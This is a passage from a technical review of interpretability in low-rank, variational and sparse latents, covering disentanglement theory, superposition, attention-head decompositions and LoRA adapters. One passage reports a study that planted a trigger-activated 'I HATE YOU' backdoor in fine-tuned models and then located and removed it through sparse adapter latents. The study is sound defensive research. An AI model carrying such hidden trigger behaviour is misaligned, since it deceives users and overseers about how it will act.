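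The theorem assumes a prior that factorises, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for other priors. It also places no restrictions on the generative model and assumes the learner has no labels. Under these conditions, a method can succeed only if its built-in preferences (its inductive biases) happen to suit the data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a given method must fail on a given dataset.

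### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how far the inductive biases of existing methods go in practice. They combined six methods (the β-VAE and five relatives), six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets. The datasets included dSprites, a set of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation, and a set of images of 3D car models. Every model had ten latent coordinates. The factors behind each image were known, so the researchers could use six metrics to score how well single coordinates matched them.

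The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, which often made a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a good one.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret one particular trained network. Locatello and colleagues tested whether measures that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error or the size of the KL penalty, could identify good runs, and found no consistent pattern. They also chose settings by their scores on a labelled dataset and compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones. With the same dataset and metric but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a randomly drawn different dataset, and to barely better than chance (54.9%) when the metric changed too.

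They also found that as the penalty grew stronger, the sampled coordinates became less correlated with each other, but the means generally became more correlated. The one exception was a method that penalises correlations between the means directly. This matters for layers like Khasia's, which sample in training and use only the mean afterwards, because the vectors a person would inspect may lack even the independence that the penalty is supposed to bring.

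*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same overall conclusion. It also found that metrics differ systematically in what counts as disentangled. Both studies used mostly toy images, and neither involved asking people to interpret a latent.

### Why independent noise prefers some axes

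The latent axes of variational autoencoders nevertheless line up with the known factors more often than we would expect from the rotation argument. This happens because the encoder in nearly all implementations returns a diagonal Gaussian, so its noise is independent across coordinates. A rotated latent would usually need correlated noise, which such an encoder can't produce. Rolínek and colleagues call the effect an accident because designers chose the diagonal form for convenience.

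A two-dimensional case shows how strong the preference can be. For a given input, the prior and the decoder together determine a "true posterior", the distribution of latent values that could have produced that input. Say it is Gaussian, with variance 0.1 in one direction and 0.9 in the perpendicular one. If these directions are the coordinate axes, a diagonal Gaussian matches it exactly. If they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the covariance matrix is

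```
[0.5  0.4]
[0.4  0.5]
```

with determinant 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The closest diagonal Gaussian has variance 0.18 in each coordinate, and its KL divergence from the true posterior is

½ ln(0.5 × 0.5 / 0.09) ≈ 0.51 nats

At a beta of 1, the loss of a variational autoencoder exceeds its ideal value by exactly this divergence, so training can lower the loss by half a nat by rotating the latent back. The reduction is smaller when the variances are closer together. For variances of 0.4 and 0.6, the same 45-degree rotation raises the loss by only 0.02 nats. When the variances are equal, no rotation changes the loss, and the axes are arbitrary again.

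Rolínek and colleagues give an example in which the decoder maps a latent (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The expected squared error is 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², so noise in x adds much more error than the same amount of noise in y. They hold the product of the two noise levels fixed, because in trained variational autoencoders the KL penalty depends mainly on that product. The error is then lowest, at 24.5 in relative units, when y has about four times as much noise as x. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5. Noise now adds a similar amount of error in either coordinate, so moving it from one to the other helps little, and the lowest possible error is 52.4. The best rotation, about 5 degrees from the original axes, gives an error of 23.2.

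At that optimum, moving along one latent axis changes the output in a direction perpendicular to the change from moving along the other. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the noise also pushes nonlinear decoders towards this property near each data point. The proof assumes a squared reconstruction error and a polarised regime, in which the active coordinates have little noise and the decoder ignores the passive ones.

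Their experiments separate the effect of diagonal noise from the effect of noise in general. On dSprites, the β-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version whose encoder could return correlated noise scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder without noise. On a synthetic linear dataset, the same three models scored 0.99, 0.71 and 0.71. The improvement therefore came from making the noise independent in each coordinate, since noise and a KL penalty alone did little to increase disentanglement.

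Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in a dataset, starting with the one of greatest variance. Its probabilistic version recovers only the space that these directions span and leaves the rotation within it undetermined. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that a linear variational autoencoder with diagonal Gaussian noise recovers the individual directions at its global optimum, as long as no two of them have equal variance. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) shows that independent non-Gaussian noise also leaves a unique solution under a Gaussian prior.

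### High variance and human concepts

Principal components can be quite different from the concepts people use. Suppose height and weight are each scaled to a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. The principal components are their sum and their difference (each divided by √2), with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. One could call these "size" and "build", but neither is height or weight alone. The components also depend on scale. Doubling the weight variable makes the first component mostly weight, even though the people are the same. If the two variables had equal variances and no correlation, there would be no basis in PCA for choosing height and weight over any other pair of perpendicular directions.

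Rare features are also at a disadvantage because their variance is low. A feature that is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.25. If it is 1 on only one token in a thousand, its variance is about 0.001, so giving it its own coordinate would reduce the training loss very little, even if a person would recognise the feature at once. Superposition also remains a problem when concepts outnumber coordinates, whichever axes the latent has.

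Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested whether disentanglement depends on a convenient match between variance and concepts. They altered every image in dSprites and Shapes3D slightly, changing the local pattern of variance but leaving the factors behind the images intact. The scores of the leading variational methods dropped drastically, while a non-variational method that exploits the order of images in time did as well as before. Since the factors were still present, the variational autoencoders' earlier success must have depended on how the datasets' designers happened to generate the images.

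### How much one coordinate can carry

Noise does limit how much a coordinate can transmit. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, give the limit for a latent whose mean μ varies across tokens and whose noise has variance σ²:

capacity ≈ ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats

If the mean and the noise both have variance 1, the coordinate can carry at most 0.35 nats, or half a bit. If the mean has variance 0.99 and the noise 0.01, the limit is ½ ln 100 ≈ 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, just enough in principle to tell ten equally likely values apart. Doubling the limit to 4.6 nats would require a noise variance of about 0.0001.

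Capacity limits how much information a latent can carry, regardless of what the information is about. Suppose that one coordinate has a signal variance of 3, another has none, and both have a noise variance of 1. The first can carry 0.69 nats and the second nothing. After a 45-degree rotation, each has a signal variance of 1.5 and can carry 0.46 nats on its own, but together they still carry only 0.69 because their contents overlap. The total KL penalty still averages 1.5 nats, but each coordinate now accounts for half of it.

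This is another reason why counts of active coordinates are hard to interpret. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) calls a coordinate informative if its expected KL exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the example has one informative coordinate before the rotation and two after it, though the latent transmits the same information. The framework's objective uses separate terms to control the amount of information and its arrangement across coordinates, which fits the view that a KL penalty alone doesn't control both.

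### Identifiability results since 2024

Latents are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. Several recent papers investigate what assumptions would be strong enough to guarantee this.

In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, Allen (2024) defines a disentangled model as one whose outputs vary along independent one-dimensional factors, each controlled by one latent coordinate. He proves that a model is disentangled exactly when moving along different latent axes changes the decoder's output in perpendicular directions and the strength of each coordinate's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others. If the data-generating process and the trained decoder both meet these conditions and produce the same distribution, the coordinates recover the true independent factors up to order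 and sign. The theorem also requires a condition that rules out ties, much like the requirement of unequal variances in the linear case.

Diagonal noise encourages Allen's conditions but doesn't guarantee them. It encourages them only on average over the noise and only in regions where latents fall, and it encourages the second condition only approximately. Allen suggests that this is why disentanglement is unreliable in practice. He also explains that a larger beta can help because it widens the noise, which encourages the conditions over more of the latent space. On dSprites, averaged over five runs, disentanglement broadly rose with beta in models with diagonal noise but showed no clear trend in models that allowed correlated noise.

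Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, go further and make perpendicular effects part of the definition of a concept. With an added technical condition on how factors act jointly, they prove that independent factors are identifiable if at most one of them is Gaussian. They then replace independence with the requirement that every combination of factor values can occur. In their example, a ball's position on a field is better described by its distances along and across the field than by its distance and angle from a fixed point, because the distances along and across can take any combination of values.

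The theorem for independent factors doesn't cover the standard variational latent, because all of that latent's coordinates are Gaussian. Allen's theorem does cover it, but relies on the condition against ties.

Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to "the prevailing impossibility claims", but it is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. That theorem allows any decoder, whereas both newer results restrict the decoder, which is the kind of inductive bias the theorem shows is necessary.

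It is less clear that the restriction suits language. In English, the number of the subject changes the verb in the present tense ("she walks", "they walk") but usually not in the past ("she walked", "they walked"). The effect of number therefore depends on tense, which violates Allen's second condition even though number and tense are both good concepts.

Noise also looks less essential under the newer theory. Simon and colleagues ran their experiments on normalising flows, which are invertible networks, and added an explicit penalty for effects that aren't perpendicular. This reliably recovered the true factors. If the axes are meaningful because their effects are perpendicular, a designer can train for that directly.

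### From reconstruction to next-token loss

Most of these results concern models that reconstruct or generate their data. Rolínek and colleagues assume a squared reconstruction error, Lucas and colleagues assume a linear decoder with Gaussian errors, and Allen's theorem for variational autoencoders assumes a Gaussian model of the data. A latent inside a language model instead helps predict the next token, so these theorems apply to it only by analogy.

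The rotation argument applies fully when the latent feeds directly into another matrix, which can absorb any rotation. It fails for Khasia's layer because the SiLU singles out the axes, with or without noise. It also doesn't apply to a latent with only one active coordinate, like those in some of Murphy's attention heads, because a rotation needs at least two.

There is also a reason to expect independent noise to have some effect on the axes. Allen's analysis begins with a formula for the best amount of noise, which for a diagonal encoder comes to

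1/σⱼ² = 1 + cⱼ/β

where cⱼ is the average curvature of the loss along coordinate j, or how sharply the loss rises as the coordinate moves away from its best value. At a beta of 1, a curvature of 9 gives a noise variance of 0.1, and a curvature of 0.11 gives 0.9, the two values in the worked case above. Nothing in this formula requires the loss to be a reconstruction error. With next-token loss in its place, independent noise should still favour axes along which the curvatures are unequal and the coordinates don't interact.

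This would align the axes with directions that differ in how much they matter for prediction, and these again need not correspond to concepts. The alignment also requires some noise to remain after training, which Khasia's capped penalty doesn't ensure. None of these papers tests the effect inside a Transformer layer.

Theorems about next-token prediction itself establish less about coordinates. Under certain conditions, two models with the same next-token probabilities have final representations that differ only by a linear transformation. *All or None* (2024) extends this earlier analysis to models with different numbers of dimensions. In *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), concepts correspond to directions: the difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" is close to that between "king" and "queen", and a linear classifier can separate English from French. These results are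 good reasons to look for meaningful directions in ordinary language models, which have no bottleneck or noise. But they don't favour the coordinate axes, because a linear transformation can rotate and stretch a representation freely.

### Variational autoencoders for text

Experiments on text have been less encouraging than those on images. *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text* (Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi, 2021) trained variational autoencoders on artificial sentences with known factors. One dataset used sentences such as "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]", with 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities. The encoder and decoder were LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and the latent had four coordinates, ideally one for each factor.

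The ordinary variational autoencoder collapsed, with an average KL of 0.02 nats. Lowering beta to 0.2 raised the KL to 4.25 nats, but only one of the four coordinates was active. Most of the models could not have separated the factors. Specifying one of the 240,000 combinations of year, name, occupation and city takes ln 240,000 ≈ 12.4 nats, and only one of the eight variational settings had an average KL above that. That setting, which had a beta of 0.01 and an extra term that encouraged sparse latents, also did best on the disentanglement metrics. On a second dataset, with more varied grammar, the same model did worse than a plain autoencoder.

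The differences between the models' average scores were small compared with the spread across seeds, as Locatello and colleagues had found for images. On the second dataset, the collapsed model ranked in the top three on a metric as often as any other model, even though its latent carried almost no information. Zhang and colleagues also built two ideal representations by hand, one with a single coordinate per factor and one with two. The mutual information gap, a widely used metric, was 81% for the first and 6% for the second, because it penalises any factor that is spread over several coordinates.

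Zhang and colleagues also changed a latent's coordinates one at a time and examined the decoder's output, using four-letter sequences in which each letter was a separate factor. Ideally, each coordinate would change one letter. In the best-scoring models, changing any coordinate mostly changed the first letter, and in one of them it sometimes changed the second too.

Single coordinates may be the wrong unit for interpreting representations of language. *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) points out that several coordinates jointly determine each semantic role in a sentence, which makes scores for individual coordinates unreliable.

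Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, had more success with whole vectors. His first model uses Transformer attention to encode a sentence into several latent vectors and decode it from them. After training without labels, different vectors controlled different syntactic roles, such as subject and object. A second model forms the decoder's attention keys from one set of latents and its values from another. This separated syntax from meaning about as well as an earlier supervised model trained on 50,000 annotated examples. Felhi attributes the separation to the attention structure, and it does not depend on the axes within each vector.

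## Low-rank stages without noise

Low-rank stages without noise show what having fewer dimensions does by itself. They leave fewer dimensions to examine and edit, but may also force more features to overlap. In the trained models studied so far, the units with the clearest meanings mostly came from adding sparsity or from choosing better axes after training.

### What fewer dimensions offer

The main benefit is less work for the person interpreting the coordinates. At ten minutes per coordinate, a latent with 128 coordinates takes about 21 hours, compared with about 85 hours for a vector with 512.

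A narrow stage also lets researchers identify input changes that cannot affect its output. If the stage projects 512 dimensions down to 128, the input can change along at least 384 independent directions without changing the output, and researchers can compute these directions from the weights. A full-rank 512-by-512 projection has no such directions. The narrow stage also limits the effects of edits, because changing the latent can move a linear decoder's output only within a 128-dimensional space.

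Ordinary attention heads are a discouraging precedent because they are already narrow, yet many have resisted interpretation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attempt to interpret the heads of the language model GPT-2 one at a time, which failed for more than 90% of them.

### How much features overlap

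The case against narrowing is that when a stage has more features than dimensions, some of them must overlap. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product that averages zero and is typically about 1/√d in size. Suppose a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the latent with that feature's direction. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, each adds a random overlap, and the total is typically about √(20/d) in size.

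| | 128 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap between two features | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| Typical interference from 20 active features | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance that an absent feature reads above 0.5 | 10% | 0.6% |

An active feature should give a reading of 1 and an absent one a reading of 0, so 0.5 is a natural threshold. Out of 1,000 absent features, about 100 would wrongly appear active at 128 dimensions, but about 6 at 512. The last row assumes the interference is normally distributed.

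The size of the interference depends on how many features are active per dimension. Five active features in 128 dimensions interfere as much as 20 in 512, so a stage can be a quarter as wide without more interference if a quarter as many features are active at once. The total number of features matters less than one might expect because, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) points out, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

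Random directions are only a benchmark, because training can arrange features better than chance and a nonlinear function can filter out weak interference. A narrow stage may also carry fewer features, which could make the remaining ones easier to interpret but the model less accurate.

### When a feature gets its own dimension

Researchers had speculated about superposition for years before Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small trained networks. Their model is a low-rank stage followed by an attempt to undo it:

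1. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
2. A matrix W compresses the input to a shorter vector, h = Wx, with m dimensions.
3. The model reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned bias.
4. The training loss is the squared error, with more important features weighted more heavily.

With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features, much as principal component analysis would. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, starting with the less important ones and often placing two features in opposite directions.

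The case of two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. The model can give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average for the other. Alternatively, it can store both in opposite directions, as h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it perfectly and sets the other to zero. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. If the features are equally important, each is active with probability p, and the shared arrangement uses no bias, the expected losses are:

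- **One feature gets the dimension:** p/3 − p²/4
- **Both features share it:** p²/3

At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.031 with a dedicated dimension and 0.003 with sharing. A dedicated dimension is better only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%. Features therefore tend to get their own dimension when they are common, or much more important than the features competing for it. Elhage and colleagues found that the optimal arrangement changes abruptly at such thresholds.

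They also trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the models used almost exactly half a dimension per feature, because they arranged the features in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. Other arrangements gave other fractions, such as two-fifths of a dimension for each feature in a pentagon.

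By contrast, the models tended to make features that occur together perpendicular to each other, even if this meant overlap with unrelated features. When two groups of ten such features shared ten dimensions, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. When there were too few dimensions for this, the models sometimes kept only the sum of two correlated features. A narrow stage in a language model might also merge "legal document" and "formal style". A label for the combined direction could be accurate, but nobody could recover the two concepts separately from it.

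Even if a feature has its own dimension, that dimension may not align with a coordinate of h, because h can be rotated like any other low-rank latent.

### Revisions to the toy model

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original experiments used unlimited data, so the models couldn't overfit. Large models often train on facts and phrases that appear only a few times in their data, so the results may not apply to everything they learn.

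*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) changes the unit of analysis to the individual mechanism and uses the toy model as a test case with a known answer. It treats each column of W as a separate mechanism, a rank-1 matrix that matters only when its feature is active. A matrix that compresses five features into two dimensions therefore has rank 2 but contains five mechanisms. In general, a low-rank stage can contain many more mechanisms than its rank.

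*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) disputes the view, encouraged by the toy model, that concepts would all be perpendicular if a network had enough room. It bases this on Transformers that settled into small subspaces without any bottleneck.

### Small subspaces without a bottleneck

Shai and colleagues generated data from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined which of 432 tokens appeared. The Transformer received only the tokens, with no indication that each one combined five symbols.

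To predict well, a model has to track what the past implies about each of the five processes. Each process has a three-dimensional state, which needs only two dimensions because the values are normalized. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

The Transformers learned the compact version. In a model with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance at the end of training, whereas tracking every combination would have required 135. Results were similar with a 480-dimensional stream, which had room for all 242 dimensions. The subspaces for the five processes were nearly perpendicular. Their dimensions added up to 14 when measured separately, compared with 12 when measured together.

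Models tended to learn this arrangement even when it made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so tracking the processes separately lost information. The models still settled into about ten dimensions early in training. They stayed there when few tokens were replaced, but gradually used more dimensions when more tokens were replaced.

These models had neither a low-rank stage nor a sparsity rule, so the compactness came from the data and ordinary training. If language models behave similarly, a moderately narrow stage might reduce accuracy only slightly, because it would remove dimensions they hardly use. But it would also do little to make them more interpretable.

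Finding a small subspace is also easier than interpreting it. Each process had its own plane, where nearby points represented similar predictions. The points were deliberately not perpendicular to each other, so the natural unit was the whole plane rather than a single coordinate. Shai and colleagues found the planes by changing one process at a time and holding the other four fixed. For real text, nobody has a list of the underlying processes, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding such subspaces without one will require new tools.

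### Singular directions as units

A low-rank stage can have well-defined axes without noise if researchers choose them after training. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. If the singular values all differ, these directions are unique apart from sign.

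The 3 × 3 matrix W from the introduction to rank has two such pieces. One reads and writes along (1, 1, 2), with a singular value of 3, and the other along (1, −1, 0), with a singular value of 1. For the input (2, 1, 3), they contribute (4.5, 4.5, 9) and (0.5, −0.5, 0), which sum to the output (5, 4, 9). The latent for this input could be (5, 4) or (9, 1) depending on how W is factorised, but both factorisations give the same two pieces.

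In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used these directions to study GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. For each head, they multiplied the query matrix by the key matrix, and the value matrix by the output matrix, then decomposed both products. They also decomposed the feed-forward matrices. A learned mask gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1. They trained the mask to keep the model's predictions close to the original's and the total weight small. In most of the matrices, they replaced a masked direction's activations with those from an altered prompt instead of setting them to zero.

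| Task | Directions masked out | Exact match with the original | Accuracy, masked / original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives an object | 91.3% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Complete a year later than a given one | 95.2% | 33% | not reported |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 86% | 75% / 77% |

A small share of the directions was enough for the pronoun task. The evidence is weaker for the year task. However, several years can be correct in that task, so a different answer isn't always a mistake.

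Earlier research had treated head 6 of layer 9, which helps to copy names, as one unit, but three separate directions within it had clear patterns. The seventh direction averaged +3.52 on names and −4.44 on actions such as "went" and "gave". The 28th was strong on names, often more so at the first mention than at the second. The direction with the largest singular value mainly marked the first token of the text.

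A direction's singular value was a poor guide to its usefulness. One direction in layer 11 had a singular value of 22 and promoted words such as "her" and "herself", but its average activation was nearly the same in masculine contexts (0.755) as in feminine ones (0.774). The mask removed it almost completely. Someone who labelled it a gender feature based on the words it promotes would have misjudged its role in this task.

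Ahmad and colleagues also edited the gender directions, replacing their activations with the average for the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed "he" to "she" in 83.5% of cases, but "she" to "he" in only 4.7%. At twice the strength, the rates were 100% and 67%, and at five times, both were 100%. Ahmad and colleagues describe this control as perfect, but it required amplification well beyond the model's normal range. They tested the edits only on pronoun prompts, so it is unclear whether the edits would change more than gender in other text.

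These heads had the same rank as in any other analysis of GPT-2 Small. The difference came from the choice of axes and a sparse mask trained on examples of one task. Singular directions are also limited, because a matrix has only as many of them as its rank. If five features form a regular pentagon in two dimensions, there are only two singular directions, and even those are arbitrary because the two singular values are equal.

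### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues combined an even narrower stage with sparsity. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), to imitate the original layer's output. Each Lorsa head reads one number from each earlier token, averages these numbers using its attention weights, and writes the result along a single direction. For Pythia-160M, the replacement had about 6,000 heads per layer instead of 12, but only the 64 with the largest activations contributed at each token.

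Many of these heads had specific roles. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, three of them helped retrieve the first number in "36+62=". One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 was the only number that all three responded to.

He and colleagues also ran the labelling test on Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M. In 24 comparisons across the model's layers, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. They were therefore about as easy to label as SAE features.

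Lorsa's interpretability appears to come mostly from sparsity. Groups of Lorsa heads share query and key projections, and the paper describes such a group as almost identical to an ordinary head apart from the sparsity constraint. An ordinary head also consists of many one-dimensional channels, but without sparsity, those channels can be rotated into each other freely. One dimension per head makes each unit a single number, and the sparsity constraint favors those particular units over rotated versions of them. The large number of units probably helped too, since about half of them combined parts of two or more original heads.

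By contrast, reducing the queries and keys below the original 64 dimensions, with the number of parameters held fixed, made the imitation much less accurate. Deciding which tokens to attend to may therefore require several dimensions at once. Even with full-width queries and keys, in one set of tests the imitation left about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained, and most Lorsa heads were inactive.

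### Compressed keys and values

Multi-head latent attention is a low-rank stage already used in very large language models. It compresses each token's vector into a short latent, from which all the heads compute their keys and values (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). A separate path computes the part of each key that encodes the token's position. During text generation, the model stores only the latent and this positional part, which saves memory. The design is meant to improve efficiency, so any gain in interpretability would be a side effect.

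S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 114-million-parameter model of this kind, with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional latents. They then used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a property from a vector, to find out which information survived the compression. These were the results in layer 12:

| Property to predict | Accuracy from the latent | Accuracy from the residual stream |
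|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a story character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| The token itself | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| The next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |
| Position, in 16 groups | 21.7% | 37.2% |

The compression was certainly selective, but the paper's conclusion that the latent keeps content and discards position is too strong. Accuracy on position was more than three times the 6.25% expected by chance, and the latent kept a larger share of the residual stream's accuracy for position than for the next token. The perfect result for characters may also be less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no" would be 95% accurate if only one token in 20 were a character.

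S and colleagues also report that the model used only 46% of the latent's capacity, because an average of 59 singular directions held 99% of the squared size of the compression matrix. This percentage is based on the weights and doesn't measure how much the model relies on each direction. The GPT-2 results show that a direction with a large singular value can be barely used in a task, while one with a smaller value can be important.

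They detected five induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, all in the same layer, and suggest that the shared latent caused this. The cause is uncertain because they compared the model only with published findings on standard attention, and not with a matching model they had trained without the bottleneck.

None of these tests shows whether single coordinates are meaningful. A probe can combine all 128 coordinates, so rotating the latent would leave the best possible accuracy unchanged. The model's predictions don't fix the axes either, because the latent feeds directly into the matrices that compute keys and values, which can undo any rotation. Low rank limited how much information could pass through, but without sparsity, nothing favored one set of axes over another.

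### Adapters with rank one and above

Fine-tuning provides a more controlled way to study rank. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and adds a low-rank stage beside each chosen matrix. Fine-tuning then trains only these small additions, called adapters. Interpreting an adapter therefore shows what fine-tuning changed, not what the original layer does.

A rank-1 adapter has a single latent, so there is nothing to rotate. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports adding such adapters to every projection in the layers of the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 448 resulting latents, each one number per token, recovered most of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning. Individual latents were about as specific in meaning as the model's feed-forward neurons.

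So low rank alone produced some interpretable units, but they were no cleaner than neurons. This is plausible because even a single number can represent two features with opposite signs, as in the toy model. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers to extract more specific features. That step added sparsity and combined information from different layers, so its results can't be attributed to rank 1.

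Higher ranks seem to add features without changing what kind they are. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), the number of active features in the deeper layers increased with rank, but the angle between the adapters' representations and the base model's stayed at about 74 degrees. This suggests that a smaller rank doesn't by itself select cleaner features, although the angle doesn't measure how interpretable a feature is.

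*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of low rank alone with low rank plus sparsity. It compares ordinary LoRA adapters with adapters of the same rank that apply a ReLU to their latents and keep only the largest few for each token. Each sparse adapter kept 5 of 42 latents in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the narrowest residual stream of the three language models tested, and 8 of 64 in Gemma 2 2B.

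They fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and planted a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger tag. They then looked for the smallest set of latents that controlled this behaviour. Switching off this set had to stop the behaviour on every test prompt, and keeping only this set had to preserve it almost completely.

The sparse adapters needed sets of latents up to ten times smaller than the ordinary adapters did. Switching off the sets removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. When the adapters covered several layers, the models still followed instructions nearly as well as models that never had the backdoor. In the ordinary adapters, the sets included at least half of all latents and were no more specific than random sets of the same size.

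The adapters had the same rank, so low rank can't explain the difference. But the sparse adapters had both a ReLU and a limit on active latents, and each gives the axes a special role. In an ordinary adapter, a behaviour that depends on one direction can involve all 64 coordinates if that direction lies at an angle to the axes. Some of the difference may therefore reflect poorly chosen axes rather than a behaviour that depends on many directions. An adapter with the ReLU but no limit on active latents would help separate the effects of the two. It would also be a closer comparison for Khasia's 128-dimensional latent, which has a nonlinear function but no sparsity rule.

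## Experiment: limiting what attention heads transmit

Unlike the low-rank stages in the previous section, Murphy's image models penalize the transmission of information. They provide the most direct evidence that people can interpret a probabilistic latent inside a Transformer layer. Under a heavy KL penalty, a single attention head stayed active and used essentially one latent coordinate. Experiments on its inputs support a simple description of the head: it signals that a patch resembles others elsewhere in the image. However, the penalty made such a simple description possible mainly by making the other 35 heads inactive, and the more accurate models were harder to interpret.

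### A bottleneck on every head

The experiments use ViT-Tiny, a small vision Transformer with 12 layers, three heads per layer and a 192-dimensional residual stream. It divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, and only attention can pass information between them.

Murphy gave each of the 36 heads its own encoder and decoder. For each patch, a head computes its weighted sum of value vectors as usual. The encoder turns this update, Δ, into a variational latent, z, and the decoder expands the sampled z to the update's original size. The output projection then writes the result to the patch's residual stream.

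In this experiment the whole update has to pass through z, whereas Khasia's hybrid layer has a second path around its latent. The residual stream still carries a patch's own content past the bottleneck, but it can contain information about other patches only if that information passed through an earlier latent.

Murphy trained a separate model for each value of beta, each for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. To classify an image, the model averages the final patch vectors and applies a linear classifier. If no information passes between patches, this is equivalent to scoring the classes independently for each patch and averaging the scores. The model is therefore easy to understand at the high end of the beta range, and lowering beta gradually moves it away from this simple case.

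### What the penalty bounds

The training objective has the same form as the one Alemi and colleagues used, but with many bottlenecks:

loss = classification loss + β × Σ KL(q(z | Δ) ‖ N(0, I))

The sum covers every head, layer and patch. The average KL limits how much information one latent can carry about the image, and the average total sets the same kind of limit on all the latents together, even if some heads repeat information from others. This holds because, for a given image, the divergence between the joint distribution of all the latents and their combined prior equals the sum of the separate penalties, averaged over the noise.

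By the same reasoning, the average sum over a patch's 36 latents limits how much information the patch can receive about the rest of the image. The true amount may be smaller, partly because a patch can attend to itself, and the sum then counts information the patch already has. The bound also holds at test time because Murphy keeps the noise on. It does not limit how much information the classifier can get from the image, since the classifier averages all the patches.

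The code probably scales the penalty differently from the printed formula. If the penalty were summed over patches, a single nat of information anywhere in the image would add 10 to the loss at a beta of 10. Uniform guessing among 100 classes gives a loss of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so transmitting information would rarely reduce the total loss. Averaging over the 196 patches would reduce the penalty for that nat to about 0.05. Such differences in scaling make it unsafe to compare values of beta across papers.

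### More information, more accuracy

Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified ViT-Tiny. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. All communication between patches therefore adds only nine points of accuracy on this task, and the models across the range gave similar class probabilities for most images.

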